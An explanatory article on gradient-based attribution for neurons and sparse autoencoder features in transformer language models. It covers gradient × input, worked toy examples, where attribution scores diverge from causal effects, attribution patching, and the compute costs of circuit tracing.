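# Gradient attribution for neurons and sparse features: tracing an activation back to the input, and where it fails

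## Neurons, sparse features and what an attribution score claims

Gradient attribution methods trace activity inside a neural network back to the parts of the input that produced it. When a component deep in the network activates on a text, a DNA sequence or an image, the method uses derivatives to give each part of the input a score, which is meant to represent how much that part contributed to the activation. Researchers developed these methods mainly to explain a network's final output, such as the label an image classifier gives to a photograph. People who study the internals of language models now apply the same mathematics to single components, but they have tested this use far less.

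One reason to use attribution is that a neuron's activity can depend on earlier text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. If that neuron is active on the word "the", that word explains very little. The cause is presumably an earlier word such as "colour" or "organise", which attribution is supposed to find.

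### How earlier text reaches a neuron

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. From then on the model keeps one running vector per token position. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer adds to that vector twice, once from an attention block and once from a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this for layer $i$ as

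$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = e,$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a$ the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. The running sum $r$ is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into logits, one score for each possible next token.

Attention moves information between positions. At position $q$, an attention head computes a weighted sum $\sum_k A_{qk} v_k$, where $v_k$ is a vector derived from the residual stream at position $k$ and the weights $A_{qk}$ are positive and add up to one. In models that generate text from left to right, $k$ includes only $q$ and earlier positions. The weights depend on the content at both positions, so the sum is not linear in the residual stream. The MLP works on each position separately, so an earlier token can affect a neuron at position $q$ only through attention, in the neuron's own layer or in one below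 it.

Inside the MLP, one matrix expands the vector, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate, and a second matrix (the down projection) returns the result to the width of the residual stream. A neuron is one coordinate of the expanded vector after the nonlinearity. It adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). In many recent models the activation is the product of two numbers, a gate and a value, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

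The exact point of measurement matters a good deal. Arora and colleagues searched for circuits, small sets of components that account for a behaviour, in this case the choice between a singular and a plural verb. Circuits built from neurons in the sense just given were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output. They attributed the difference between two output logits, so their result is about how neurons affect the output and does not show what makes them fire.

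### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition*, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread (2022), noted that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare in large language models, and offered an explanation. A network may have more useful concepts to represent than it has neurons. If each concept is absent from most inputs, the network can represent each one as a direction spread over many neurons, and the directions can overlap because few are in use at once. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, so it fires for many different concepts.

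A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. Researchers collect activation vectors $x$ from one place in the model and train a small network on them:

$$f = g(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

The vector $f$ has many more entries than $x$ (eight times as many in the SAEs that Arora and colleagues used), and each entry is one sparse feature. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping nearly all of $f$ at zero on any given input. The function $g$ helps set entries to zero. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and usually needs an extra penalty during training to make the features sparse enough. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. Some versions also subtract a bias from $x$ before encoding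 it. The reconstruction is never perfect, so some of $x$ belongs to no feature.

The encoder is the half that matters for attribution. When a ReLU feature is active, its value is $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the feature's row of $W_{enc}$ and $x$ is the vector at that position. This value is linear in $x$, so the hard part is tracing how the model computed $x$ from the input.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the vector it was given. Its features therefore substitute for the MLP's computation.

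In late 2026, researchers disputed whether these substitutes are needed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its founding examples. In a 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer model, found that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as a single job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with experiments on another Qwen model. Using written descriptions of its neurons, a judge model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When they silenced the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron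 activations on each forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9 percent allowance to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family the share of neurons a model needs per token falls with size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number it needs climbs from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That is a real qualification to the talk of sparsity, though it leaves the 90 percent figure untested.

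The dispute matters less for attribution than one might expect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they add to the output, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when that neuron activates does not mention John. So a neuron can have one consistent effect on the output and still activate on quite different texts, and anyone who wants to know which words activated it on a particular input has to trace that input. The same holds for a sparse feature. In what follows, "unit" means either a neuron or a sparse feature.

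### The gradient

A gradient is a list of local rates of change. For a target $t$ and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the entry $\partial t/\partial x_i$ says how fast $t$ moves per unit of change in $x_i$, for very small changes around the actual input and with the other inputs fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains neural networks, computes every entry in a single backward sweep. In a plain feedforward network the result is

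$$\frac{\partial t}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths } i \to t} \; \prod w \; \prod f'(z),$$

a sum over all routes from the input to the target, where each route contributes the product of the weights $w$ along it and the slopes $f'(z)$ of the nonlinearities it crosses. A ReLU that is off has slope zero and deletes every route through it.

Gradient attribution is appealing mostly because it is fast. The obvious alternative is to alter one input at a time and rerun the network, which requires a forward pass per input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, mention that this can take up to hours for one image. A backward pass takes about the same time however many inputs there are.

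Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to large image classifiers by differentiating a class score with respect to every pixel and displaying the absolute values as a saliency map. They acknowledged a similar technique from 2010 and noted that gradients can be used to visualize activity in any layer. In the same year, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced hidden units back to pixels with a backward pass that differs from the gradient only in how it handles ReLUs. The image patches that most strongly activated one unit seemed to have little in common, but the traces highlighted the grass in the background. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, described the plain gradient of a single neuron's activation with respect to the image, then modified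 it into guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass. This made the pictures sharper, but the method no longer computes a true gradient, and according to *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), its maps depend less on the chosen class than plain saliency maps do. A decade after the first saliency maps, Anthropic's researchers extracted features from language models, first from a one-layer transformer in 2023 and then from the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, publishing both results on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Anyone can now browse SAEs and transcoders for Google's open Gemma 3 models on the website Neuronpedia.

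### Four choices behind every score

Nobody can compute an attribution without first settling four things, and published heatmaps often leave some of them unstated.

The target is the single number being explained, such as the activation of one sparse feature at position 57. An experiment by Zeiler and Fergus illustrates why the choice of target matters. They slid a grey square over a photograph of a car and recorded both the classifier's output and the strongest feature map in a hidden layer. The feature map picked out the lettering on the car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, so an explanation of the output would have explained the feature map poorly.

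Attribution can assign credit to tokens, single coordinates of their embeddings, or intermediate components such as neurons in earlier layers. A token's embedding has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so scoring a token means reducing them to one number, most often by taking the dot product of the gradient and the embedding.

Assigning credit also requires a reference point, or baseline. Saying that a token contributed 0.8 means comparing the actual input with one in which the token is replaced, perhaps by a vector of zeros, an average embedding or another word.

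The remaining choice is the rule that divides the credit. It might use the gradient at the actual input, average the gradients along a path from the baseline to that input, or pass a fixed quantity down through the layers and split it at each one.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, divide the problem into five choices, all of which fall under the reference point and the rule as described here. Their survey covers model predictions, so it can take the target for granted. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They also describe a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Explanations of a hidden unit may not agree any better.

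Sarpong and Commey warn that gradient scores are not causal effects unless further assumptions hold. This is less of a problem for a unit inside a network than in medicine or finance, because anyone with the weights can change the input, run the model again and see how the unit's activation changes.

### Three readings of the same number

If a token gets a score of 2 for some unit, a reader might interpret the score in three different ways: the unit is sensitive to small changes in the token, the token contributes 2 to the unit's current activation, or the activation would drop by 2 without the token.

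Ancona and colleagues separate sensitivity from contribution with an example about two investments. Capital after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so the next dollar should go into the second. But the first investment supplied \$105,000 of the final \$115,000, and the second supplied \$10,000. Sensitivity and contribution rank the investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. In this example, an investment's contribution equals the effect of removing it, so removing the first would reduce the final capital by exactly \$105,000.

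They coincide because the formula is linear. Suppose instead that a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$, with $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 2$. Its activation is 3, and its sensitivity to each input is 1. Dividing the activation in proportion to the inputs gives shares of 2 and 1. Setting $x_1$ to zero switches the neuron off, a drop of 3, while setting only $x_2$ to zero leaves an activation of 1, a drop of 2. The drops add up to 5, more than the original activation of 3, because each is measured with the other input still there to offset the threshold of 3. With $x_1$ present, the threshold is already met, so $x_2$ adds its full 2. With $x_2$ present, $x_1$ needs only 1 of its 4 to reach the threshold and adds the other 3 to the activation.

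Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this. They say a method satisfies Sensitivity-$n$ if, for every set of $n$ inputs, the scores in the set add up to the change in the target when all $n$ are removed together. None of the methods they studied can satisfy this for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, because one score per input can't capture how inputs interact. When the model does behave linearly, all the methods give the same scores.

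Occlusion measures the effect of removing each pixel alone, while integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input. Researchers deleted pixels from an image of a handwritten zero in the order each method ranked them. At first, the class score changed faster with the occlusion ranking, but after about 20 pixels, deleting by the integrated gradients ranking had lowered it more. The researchers think many pixels in the centre have little effect individually but a large effect together. On film reviews, the two methods agreed for a very shallow network that behaved almost linearly.

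All of these tests used a classifier's output score as the target. The proof also applies to a unit's activation, since that is a function of the input too. The agreement on film reviews probably doesn't extend to a sparse feature halfway up a transformer, because that feature depends on the input tokens through several layers of attention and MLPs, followed by its own threshold.

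## Computing which input positions drive a feature

Tracing an activation back to the text usually starts with gradient × input, the dot product of each token's embedding with the activation's gradient with respect to that embedding. For a sparse feature computed from the residual stream at some layer, the procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on the text and keep the intermediate activations.
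2. Pick a feature and a position $p$ where it fires. Its activation there is $f = g(z)$ with $z = w \cdot x_p + b$, where $x_p$ is the residual stream at that layer and position, $w$ is the feature's encoder row, $b$ is its bias and $g$ is the SAE's nonlinearity.
3. Backpropagate from that one number, through the encoder row and then through every layer below it, down to the embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_N$.
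4. Give each position $i$ the score $A_i = e_i \cdot \partial f/\partial e_i$.

Step 3 is an application of the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} = \left(\frac{\partial x_p}{\partial e_i}\right)^{\top} g'(z)\, w.$$

Here $g'(z)\,w$ is the encoder gradient, the direction in which a small movement of $x_p$ raises the feature fastest. For an active ReLU feature, the slope $g'(z)$ is 1, so the encoder gradient is just $w$. The model's Jacobian, $\partial x_p/\partial e_i$, is a matrix of the rates at which each coordinate of $x_p$ changes with each coordinate of $e_i$. In a model of width 4,096, this matrix has about 17 million entries per token, but backpropagation never builds it. Backpropagation starts with the vector $w$ and multiplies it by each layer's derivatives, working back to the input, so one backward pass gives the gradients for all the embeddings.

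The SAE only takes $x_p$ as input, and no earlier layer depends on the SAE, so its reconstruction error doesn't affect these scores. For a neuron, the derivative of its activation with respect to the MLP's input vector replaces the encoder gradient. The rest of the procedure is the same.

### A three-token example

Consider a model small enough to check by hand, with one attention layer and embeddings of two coordinates: $e_1 = (2, 0)$, $e_2 = (0, 1)$ and $e_3 = (1, 1)$. Attention from position 3 gives the three positions weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and copies their embeddings unchanged. To keep the arithmetic simple, the weights stay fixed. The residual stream at position 3 is then

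$$h = e_3 + 0.6\,e_1 + 0.3\,e_2 + 0.1\,e_3 = (2.3,\ 1.4).$$

A ReLU feature with encoder row $(1, -1)$ and bias $-0.5$ has activation $2.3 - 1.4 - 0.5 = 0.4$ on this vector. The gradient for each token is the encoder row multiplied by that token's total weight in $h$. For token 3 the weight is 1.1, because its embedding reaches $h$ both directly and through attention.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Length of gradient | Score |
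|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0.6, −0.6) | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0.3, −0.3) | 0.42 | −0.3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1.1, −1.1) | 1.56 | 0 |

The scores add up to 0.9, while the activation is 0.4. The difference is the bias of −0.5, which belongs to no token. Token 1's score of 1.2 is correct even though it is three times the activation, because the bias and token 2's negative score offset part of it.

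The scores have this simple sum only because everything between the embeddings and $z$ is linear. In a real transformer, the attention weights also depend on the embeddings, and ordinary backpropagation adds terms for that dependence. The scores are then not guaranteed to add up to any particular value.

### Signed scores and gradient norms

Many saliency maps show the norm (length) of the gradient without multiplying by the input. In the example, this would rank token 3 first, although its score is 0. The feature is most sensitive to token 3. Raising the first coordinate of $e_3$ by 0.1 raises the activation by 0.11, while the same change to $e_1$ raises it by 0.06. But the embedding of token 3 has equal amounts of the coordinate that excites the feature and the one that suppresses it, so the token contributes nothing.

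For text, the signed score is usually the better choice. The norm measures sensitivity to tiny changes in an embedding, which is rarely what people want to know about a sentence, because a token can only be swapped for another token, whereas a pixel can become slightly brighter. The norm also doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the activation. Token 2 suppresses the feature, but a map of norms would colour it as a weaker version of token 1.

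As a compromise, some software multiplies the gradient and the embedding coordinate by coordinate, then takes the norm of the products instead of their sum. For token 3 the products are 1.1 and −1.1, so this version also ranks it first. Another drawback is that the result depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the embedding space and adjusting the weights to match would change the norm of the products, even though the model's function, the dot product and the length of the gradient would all stay the same.

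### Before or after the nonlinearity

The target can be the activation $f$ or the pre-activation $z$, the value before the nonlinearity. The two have the same gradient when a ReLU feature is on or a JumpReLU feature is above its threshold. When the feature is off, the gradient of $f$ is zero, so every position's score is zero. The scores for $z$ can still be informative. If the bias in the example were $-1$, $z$ would be $-0.1$ and the feature would be off, but the scores for $z$ would still be 1.2, −0.3 and 0. They would show that token 1 nearly turned the feature on, and that the feature would have fired without token 2.

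The pre-activation is the natural target for explaining why a feature failed to fire. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses it for every feature in its graphs. However, gradients of the pre-activation give equally definite scores for features that were never close to firing, and they ignore the effect of the nonlinearity, including competition between features in a TopK SAE.

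Gradient × input can also double-count the activation of the gated neurons in recent models, which multiply a gate by a value. Suppose the gate and the value are both linear in the input and equal 3 and 2, so the neuron's activation is 6. The derivative of a product has a term for each factor, so gradient × input gives $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 12$, twice the activation. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system for describing circuits automatically, corrects for this by halving the gradient wherever the model multiplies two such quantities.

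### Where the backward pass stops

Backpropagation can stop at any layer, and what the scores mean depends on where it stops. If it stops at $h$ in the example, the score is $(1, -1) \cdot (2.3, 1.4) = 0.9$, and all of it belongs to position 3, whose own token scored 0. Both results are correct, because the vector at position 3 does carry everything that activates the feature, but it received this from token 1 through attention. In a deep model, information moves between positions gradually over the layers, so the higher the stopping point, the less a score for position 12 reflects the word at position 12. To find the words that caused an activation, the backward pass has to go all the way to the embeddings.

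An intermediate stopping point is more useful when the scores go to earlier units instead of positions. The formula is the same, with the earlier unit's activation in place of the embedding. Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs from a kind of transcoder whose features write to all later layers. If $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$ and $z_t$ the pre-activation of a later feature $t$, the edge between them is

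$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial a_s}.$$

A token embedding can also be the source of an edge. The edge is then the embedding multiplied by the model's Jacobian and the later feature's encoder row, as in the chain rule above, but the Jacobian is computed differently. Ameisen and colleagues block the gradient at every MLP output and hold attention patterns constant, so that a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its pre-activation. An edge from a token therefore covers only the paths that avoid all the MLPs in between. Anything the token contributes through an earlier feature is counted in that feature's edge.

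One of their prompts names a fictional organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the model has to complete its acronym. Features for a word such as "Digital" feed features that promote its first letter, and these feed others that promote "DAG". The direct edges from tokens to the last group leave out the intermediate features. To recover a token's total contribution, one can either multiply the edge weights along each chain and add up the products, or backpropagate through everything, including the MLPs, as in the four steps above.

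Stopping at earlier features also brings back the reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues include it in the graph as error nodes. These have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any part of a feature's activation that comes from an error node can't be traced further back.

In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) use the same product of gradient and activation for edges between features. They describe it as following integrated gradients, but their formula takes the gradient only at the actual input instead of averaging it along a path.

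### One firing position or several

Features often fire on several tokens in a row, or once per sentence. Because differentiation is linear, a single backward pass from the sum $f_{57} + f_{80}$ gives exactly the sum of the scores for the two positions. If a token excites the feature at position 57 and suppresses it at 80, its two scores may cancel. Summing also favours early tokens in models that read from left to right, because each token can affect the feature only at its own position and later ones, so early tokens have more chances to accumulate score. Summing is useful for finding what kept a feature active throughout a passage. To explain a particular activation, it is better to use one position, usually the one where the feature is strongest.

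Another way to avoid choosing a position is to train the SAE differently. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes SAEs that receive the mean of the residual stream over a whole span $T$ of tokens, such as one turn of a conversation. The architecture and the training loss are the standard ones. The reasoning behind this is that much of a token's representation concerns that token and the one after it, and averaging smooths such detail away, so that the features have to describe something broader. In a simple ReLU version, a feature would compute

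$$f = \text{ReLU}(w \cdot \bar{x} + b), \qquad \bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} x_t,$$

so each position in the span receives the gradient $w/|T|$, and a single backward pass covers them all. This is not the same as summing an ordinary feature's activations. An ordinary feature applies its threshold at each position, so positions where it is silent drop out of the sum. Here the threshold acts once, on the average, and a position can pull the feature down even if nothing at that position would have registered in a per-token SAE.

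### What the scores show for neurons

The ADAG system uses the closest published match to this procedure. It scores the input tokens for one neuron at one position at a time, using a gradient from RelP. RelP treats the nonlinearities as constant multipliers so that the scores add up properly. Arora and colleagues call the resulting list of scores the neuron's input attribution.

They used it to test the common practice in interpretability research of describing a neuron by the tokens it fires on and the few words around them. They picked 128 neurons at random from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and searched the first 128 tokens of 1,000 web documents for the 20 passages where each neuron was most strongly active (in both the positive and the negative direction). They then computed input attributions for those activations. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of the score only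 in the first three layers, and their share kept falling in later layers.

These figures leave out the BOS token, which marks the beginning of the text and received most of the attribution in the later layers. Arora and colleagues suspect a connection with attention sinks, the tendency of attention heads to attend to the first token when no other token is more relevant. Excluding BOS is reasonable if the aim is to find informative words, but the remaining scores in those layers then cover less than half of the total attribution.

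The result fits what one would expect, since higher transformer layers have had more opportunities to gather information from distant tokens. Still, the attribution scores are the only evidence for it. The experiment did not test whether deleting the distant tokens stopped the neurons from firing, so any systematic error in the scores would carry over to the conclusion. The experiment also covered only neurons at their strongest activations, and sparse features might behave differently.

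### Features that read an MLP's output

Some SAEs take the output of an MLP as their input, which puts one more nonlinear layer between the feature and the residual stream. Backpropagation deals with this by replacing the MLP with its local slope. If $x$ is the vector entering the MLP at the firing position, then

$$n = \nabla_x \left[ w \cdot \text{MLP}(x) \right]$$

is a direction in the residual stream that does approximately the same job as the encoder row $w$ does at the MLP's output. Tracing can continue from $n$ as before. The dot product of $n$ with each token's contribution through an attention head shows what that token supplied through that head.

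The vector $n$ can also be used to find tokens outside the current text that should activate the feature at the firing position. This technique, called de-embedding, takes the dot product of $n$ with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and ranks the tokens by the result. GELU-1L, a one-layer toy transformer, has an SAE feature whose strongest examples all involve an opening bracket followed by an apostrophe. De-embedding ranks that token first, but it also ranks an unrelated Hindi character near the top. The feature does activate on text containing that character, though more weakly than on the bracket token, a response that the strongest examples don't reveal.

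Since the MLP is not linear, every input gives a different $n$, and the approach is only informative if these vectors are similar. For one feature in the two-layer model GELU-2L, they are similar when the feature is strongly active. Their mean cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for a right angle) was 0.70 across the 24 strongest of 48 examples and 0.31 across the 24 weakest. This feature fires on the apostrophe that opens a value in a Python dictionary, yet the apostrophe ranked 159th of about 48,000 tokens when the ranking used only the direct path from the embedding. With a second layer, much of the relevant information reaches the feature through other paths.

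*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes a version that needs no input text. It compares the feature's encoder row with every token embedding to predict which tokens activate the feature. Because the method never runs the model, it ignores context and cannot explain why a feature fired on one occurrence of a word and not on another. The paper also notes that some features work by changing where attention goes and may not match any recognisable token.

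### Encoder row or decoder column

Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, carry scores from SAE features back to the input of a clinical language model. They fine-tuned ModernBERT to distinguish people with cognitive impairment from healthy controls, using text generated from medical records, and trained SAEs on its last layer. Their main equation is the chain rule given above, summed over many features:

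$$\Phi_k = \sum_j \psi_j \, \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial e_k},$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, $\psi_j$ is its importance for the model's diagnosis, and $k$ runs over the coordinates of the input embedding. With $\psi$ set to 1 for one feature and 0 for the others, this is the gradient of a single feature.

To get from the features to the layer's activations, the two-step procedure in their appendix multiplies the importance scores by the decoder matrix instead of the encoder's derivative, which the chain rule requires. It uses the gradient only for the step from those activations to the input. A feature's decoder column is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction, while its encoder row is the direction that makes it fire. In most SAEs these are separate parameters, and they can differ.

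Suppose the feature in the three-token example has the decoder column $(1, 0)$. Pulling that vector back to the tokens instead of the encoder row $(1, -1)$, then multiplying by the embeddings, gives scores of 1.2, 0 and 1.1. Token 3 now looks almost as important as token 1, and the suppression by token 2 has disappeared. The scores add up to 2.3, the first coordinate of $h$, which measures how much of the decoder's direction is present, not necessarily how strongly the feature fires. Using the decoder matrix also ignores whether a feature was active. An inactive ReLU feature has an encoder derivative of zero and drops out of the chain rule, but the appendix's procedure counts it in full if its importance score is not zero.

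The procedure also uses the gradient without multiplying it by the embedding, so it measures sensitivity to each coordinate separately. The paper allows other attribution methods, such as integrated gradients, for the step back to the input. Mamalakis and colleagues judge their explanations by how sparse they are and how little they change when the input changes slightly. A network trained partly on those same measures produced their most stable explanations. Neither measure shows whether the highlighted parts of a patient's record activated a feature, so the study provides evidence about stability but doesn't test whether the tracing is correct.

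### What it costs

After the forward pass, one backward pass computes a score for every input position, for one unit at one firing position. Longer text makes each pass slower but doesn't add passes. The backward pass runs only through the layers below the unit, so units in early layers take less compute to trace than units in late ones.

Gradient attribution takes a lot of compute when there are many activations to explain, because each one needs its own backward pass. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token position, so a 100-token prompt would need about 10,000 backward passes. Occlusion would need only 100 forward passes, because removing one token and rerunning the model shows the effect on every feature at every later position. Gradients take far less compute than occlusion for explaining one activation in a long text, but lose that advantage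 for explaining every activation.

When the sources are features instead of tokens, switching off each of the $n$ active features in turn takes a number of forward passes proportional to $n$. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) say in *circuit-tracer* that this takes a lot of compute even for small models. Their open-source library implements the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, and finds the direct effects of all earlier nodes on a feature with one backward pass from that feature's input. A full graph needs one such pass for every feature in it, and the number of active features grows with the length of the text, so the library lets users limit how many features to trace. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) instead runs the model once with transcoders in place of its MLPs and isolates the relevant subgraph in a single backward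 pass.

The ADAG code saves time by keeping the record of the forward pass in memory, so that many backward passes can share it, and by processing several targets in a batch. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for 10,000 arithmetic prompts in about six hours on four GPUs.

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the backward pass. It splits every hidden vector into one component per input token and pushes all the components forward through the model together, with attention weights and MLP activations held constant. Each token's contribution to the value of any direction, at any position, is then the dot product of its component with that direction. This takes much more memory. For 128 tokens in a model of width 4,096, each layer's hidden state grows from about half a million numbers to 67 million. The rule for splitting a neuron's output is also somewhat arbitrary. It uses a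 softmax, which gives a positive share even to a token whose component is orthogonal to the neuron's input weights.

Hong and colleagues tested their scores by intervening on the input. They trained a probe, a linear classifier on hidden activations, to detect untruthful content, gave models questions accompanied by false information, and masked the tokens that contributed most to the probe's signal. On one benchmark, the false information lowered Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy from 58 to 10 percent, and masking raised it to 43 percent. An older method, which selects tokens by the probe's output at each token's own position, raised it to 26 percent with the same number of masked tokens. On another benchmark, the older method did better for two Qwen2 models. These tests all measured the model's answers, so they show that the scores identified harmful tokens, but not how closely each score matched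 a token's effect on the probe. For SAE features, the paper gives only examples.

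## What drives a feature and what the feature drives

An input attribution helps to explain why a feature fired. Whether the firing mattered to the model's answer is a separate question, and it needs a second score, the output contribution. If $\ell_j$ is the logit of a possible next token $j$, the feature's contribution to it is

$$C_j = f \, \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial f} = f \left( d \cdot \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial x_p} \right),$$

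where $d$ is the feature's decoder column and $x_p$ is the residual stream at the position where the feature fires. For a neuron, the vector that it adds to the residual stream takes the place of $d$.

Input attribution depends on the encoder row and the layers below the feature, while output contribution depends on the decoder column and the layers above it. Take the three-token example, where the feature's activation was 0.4 and token 1 had a score of 1.2. Suppose the decoder column is $(1, 0)$, and the logits for "cat" and "dog" are the dot products of the residual stream with $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$. The feature then contributes 0.8 to "cat" and nothing to "dog". Anyone studying why the model output "dog" can ignore this feature, even if its trigger is clear.

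Two SAE features from Google's Gemma 2 models show the same split. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) score each feature using the 20 tokens that its decoder column would promote most if the model converted it directly into logits. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much the highest-ranked token on the list gains when they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". A layer 8 feature whose list contains only forms of "primary" also fires on those words, so its input score is 0.822, but its output score is 0.000005. A layer 22 feature whose list contains only forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Amplifying it made the model write about a girl's messy hair.

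Something does trigger the "hair" feature despite its zero, but the words it fires on are different from the words it promotes, so finding the trigger requires tracing the input. The "primary" feature also affects the output despite its zero, though not by promoting the tokens on its list. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

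In a sample of 100 features per layer, features in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. About 60 percent of all the features had output scores below 0.01.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

The direct way to measure what a unit does is to change it. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, for example a question about Dallas and the same question about Oakland, and saves the internal activations from the second run. The researcher then repeats the first run with one activation $a$ replaced by its saved counterpart $a'$ and records the change in some target $M$, such as the logit for "Austin":

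$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a).$$

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish two directions of patching. Copying an activation from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The results can differ, for example when either of two units is enough alone. Disabling one then has no effect because the other can still produce the behaviour. Ablation is the same operation with a fixed replacement, usually zero or the unit's average activation.

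Patching every unit requires a forward pass for each one. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced after an unfinished project at Anthropic, estimates all the effects at once with a gradient:

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

The estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many units there are. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) say in *AtP* that exhaustive activation patching may take too much compute on the largest language models, which is the main reason to accept an estimate.

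Both scores at the start of this section are special cases of $\hat{\Delta}$ with $a' = 0$. If the target is a logit, $\hat{\Delta}$ is the output contribution with its sign reversed, so the contribution estimates how far the logit would fall if the unit's activation were zero. If the target is a feature's activation and $a$ is a token's embedding, the same formula gives the gradient × input score, which estimates how far the feature's activation would fall if the embedding were all zeros.

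The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant throughout the change. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) analyses the error when it doesn't. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) found that zeroing one feature changed which features a TopK SAE selected at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Standard attribution graphs miss this change.

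### What top-activating examples leave out

Most descriptions of neurons and sparse features come from a third method, in which researchers run the model over a large collection of text, pick out the passages where a unit is most active and highlight the tokens where it fires. A person or a language model then looks for what the highlighted tokens have in common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this method, attribution and the synthesis of artificial inputs as the three broad ways to explain what activates a component, and notes that highly activating passages give only correlational evidence.

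The highlighting marks only the position where the unit fires, not the earlier words whose information attention carried there. If the neuron for Commonwealth English fired on "the" in twenty passages, a reader would have to guess that the spelling of other words matters. Input attribution could point to those words.

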